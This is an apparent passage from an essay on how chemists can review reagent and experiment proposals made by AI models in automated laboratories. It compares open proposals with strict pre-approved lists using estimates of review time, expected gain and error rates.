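One new material can add many experiments. In the 38-entry example, a fifth base adds 12 combinations of solvent and temperature, or 11 after excluding tetrahydrofuran at 100 °C. At the earlier estimate of two minutes per entry, reviewing those 11 takes 22 minutes if no other exclusions or measurements are necessary. A nineteenth starting material for Granda and colleagues' robot would add 171 mixtures, which would take 5.7 hours to review at the same rate.

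The review work grows faster than the number of requests, because new materials also combine with each other. Adding 20 materials to the original 18 would create 8,170 more mixtures, which would take about 272 hours to review. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 reagents at Ginkgo, so a model could create this much work in one round. Chemists can reduce the work by approving a new material for only a few combinations.

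Reviewers slow the campaign if the robot can run mixtures faster than they can review them. At 36 experiments a day, the robot used by Granda and colleagues would need almost five days to run 171 new mixtures, so a reviewer could easily keep up. At 1,000 reactions a day, the same mixtures would take about four hours, less time than reviewing them would take. Buying a reagent or measuring its heat release can add days or weeks at either speed.

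It therefore makes sense to start with the requests that have the highest expected gain per hour of review. Suppose one reagent has a 10 percent chance of raising the best yield by 5 points and takes an hour to review. Another has a 20 percent chance of raising it by 10 points but takes eight hours. The expected gain is 0.5 points per hour for the first and 0.25 for the second, so the reagent with the smaller possible gain should go first. These chances are hard to estimate, but even a rough ranking is better than reviewing requests in the order they arrive.

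### Strict lists or case-by-case review

The main argument for open proposals is that reviewers look only at experiments someone wants to run. At ten minutes per experiment, reviewing the whole list in the cyanation campaign would take 1,000 hours, while reviewing the 192 experiments the optimizer chose would take 32. General rules can make list review much faster, but a laboratory with few planned experiments may still spend less time reviewing them case by case. Open proposals also let the model suggest materials that nobody thought to list, which could matter a great deal for a reaction without precedent, such as Chemma's coupling.

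A large automated campaign would need far more review time. OpenAI reports that the protein project tested more than 36,000 mixtures. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work. The robots would also have to wait for a reviewer, including at night.

More reviews also mean more chances for a mistake. If 1 percent of open proposals are dangerous and reviewers catch 95 percent of those, a campaign of 192 proposals has about a 9 percent chance of letting through at least one dangerous experiment. A campaign of 36,000 would let through about 18. A list can contain mistakes too, and a robot may repeat a bad entry many times. But chemists can have other people recheck the list before the campaign, when checking doesn't hold up a robot.

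The three studies do not establish how much discovery a strict list would prevent, but they show that models can suggest useful additions. For a robot that runs unattended, the best arrangement is therefore a strict list with a separate channel for requesting additions. Case-by-case review suits a short campaign on unfamiliar chemistry, where a chemist is present for every run.

A laboratory can test whether the requests are worth the effort. After chemists approve a set of additions, it can run one campaign with the old list and another with the extended list, using the same model, starting data and number of experiments. If the extended list gives better results over several such pairs, the benefit of the additions outweighs the added difficulty of searching a longer list. The comparison should also count the hours chemists spend on review, since they could have spent them on their own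 experiments.
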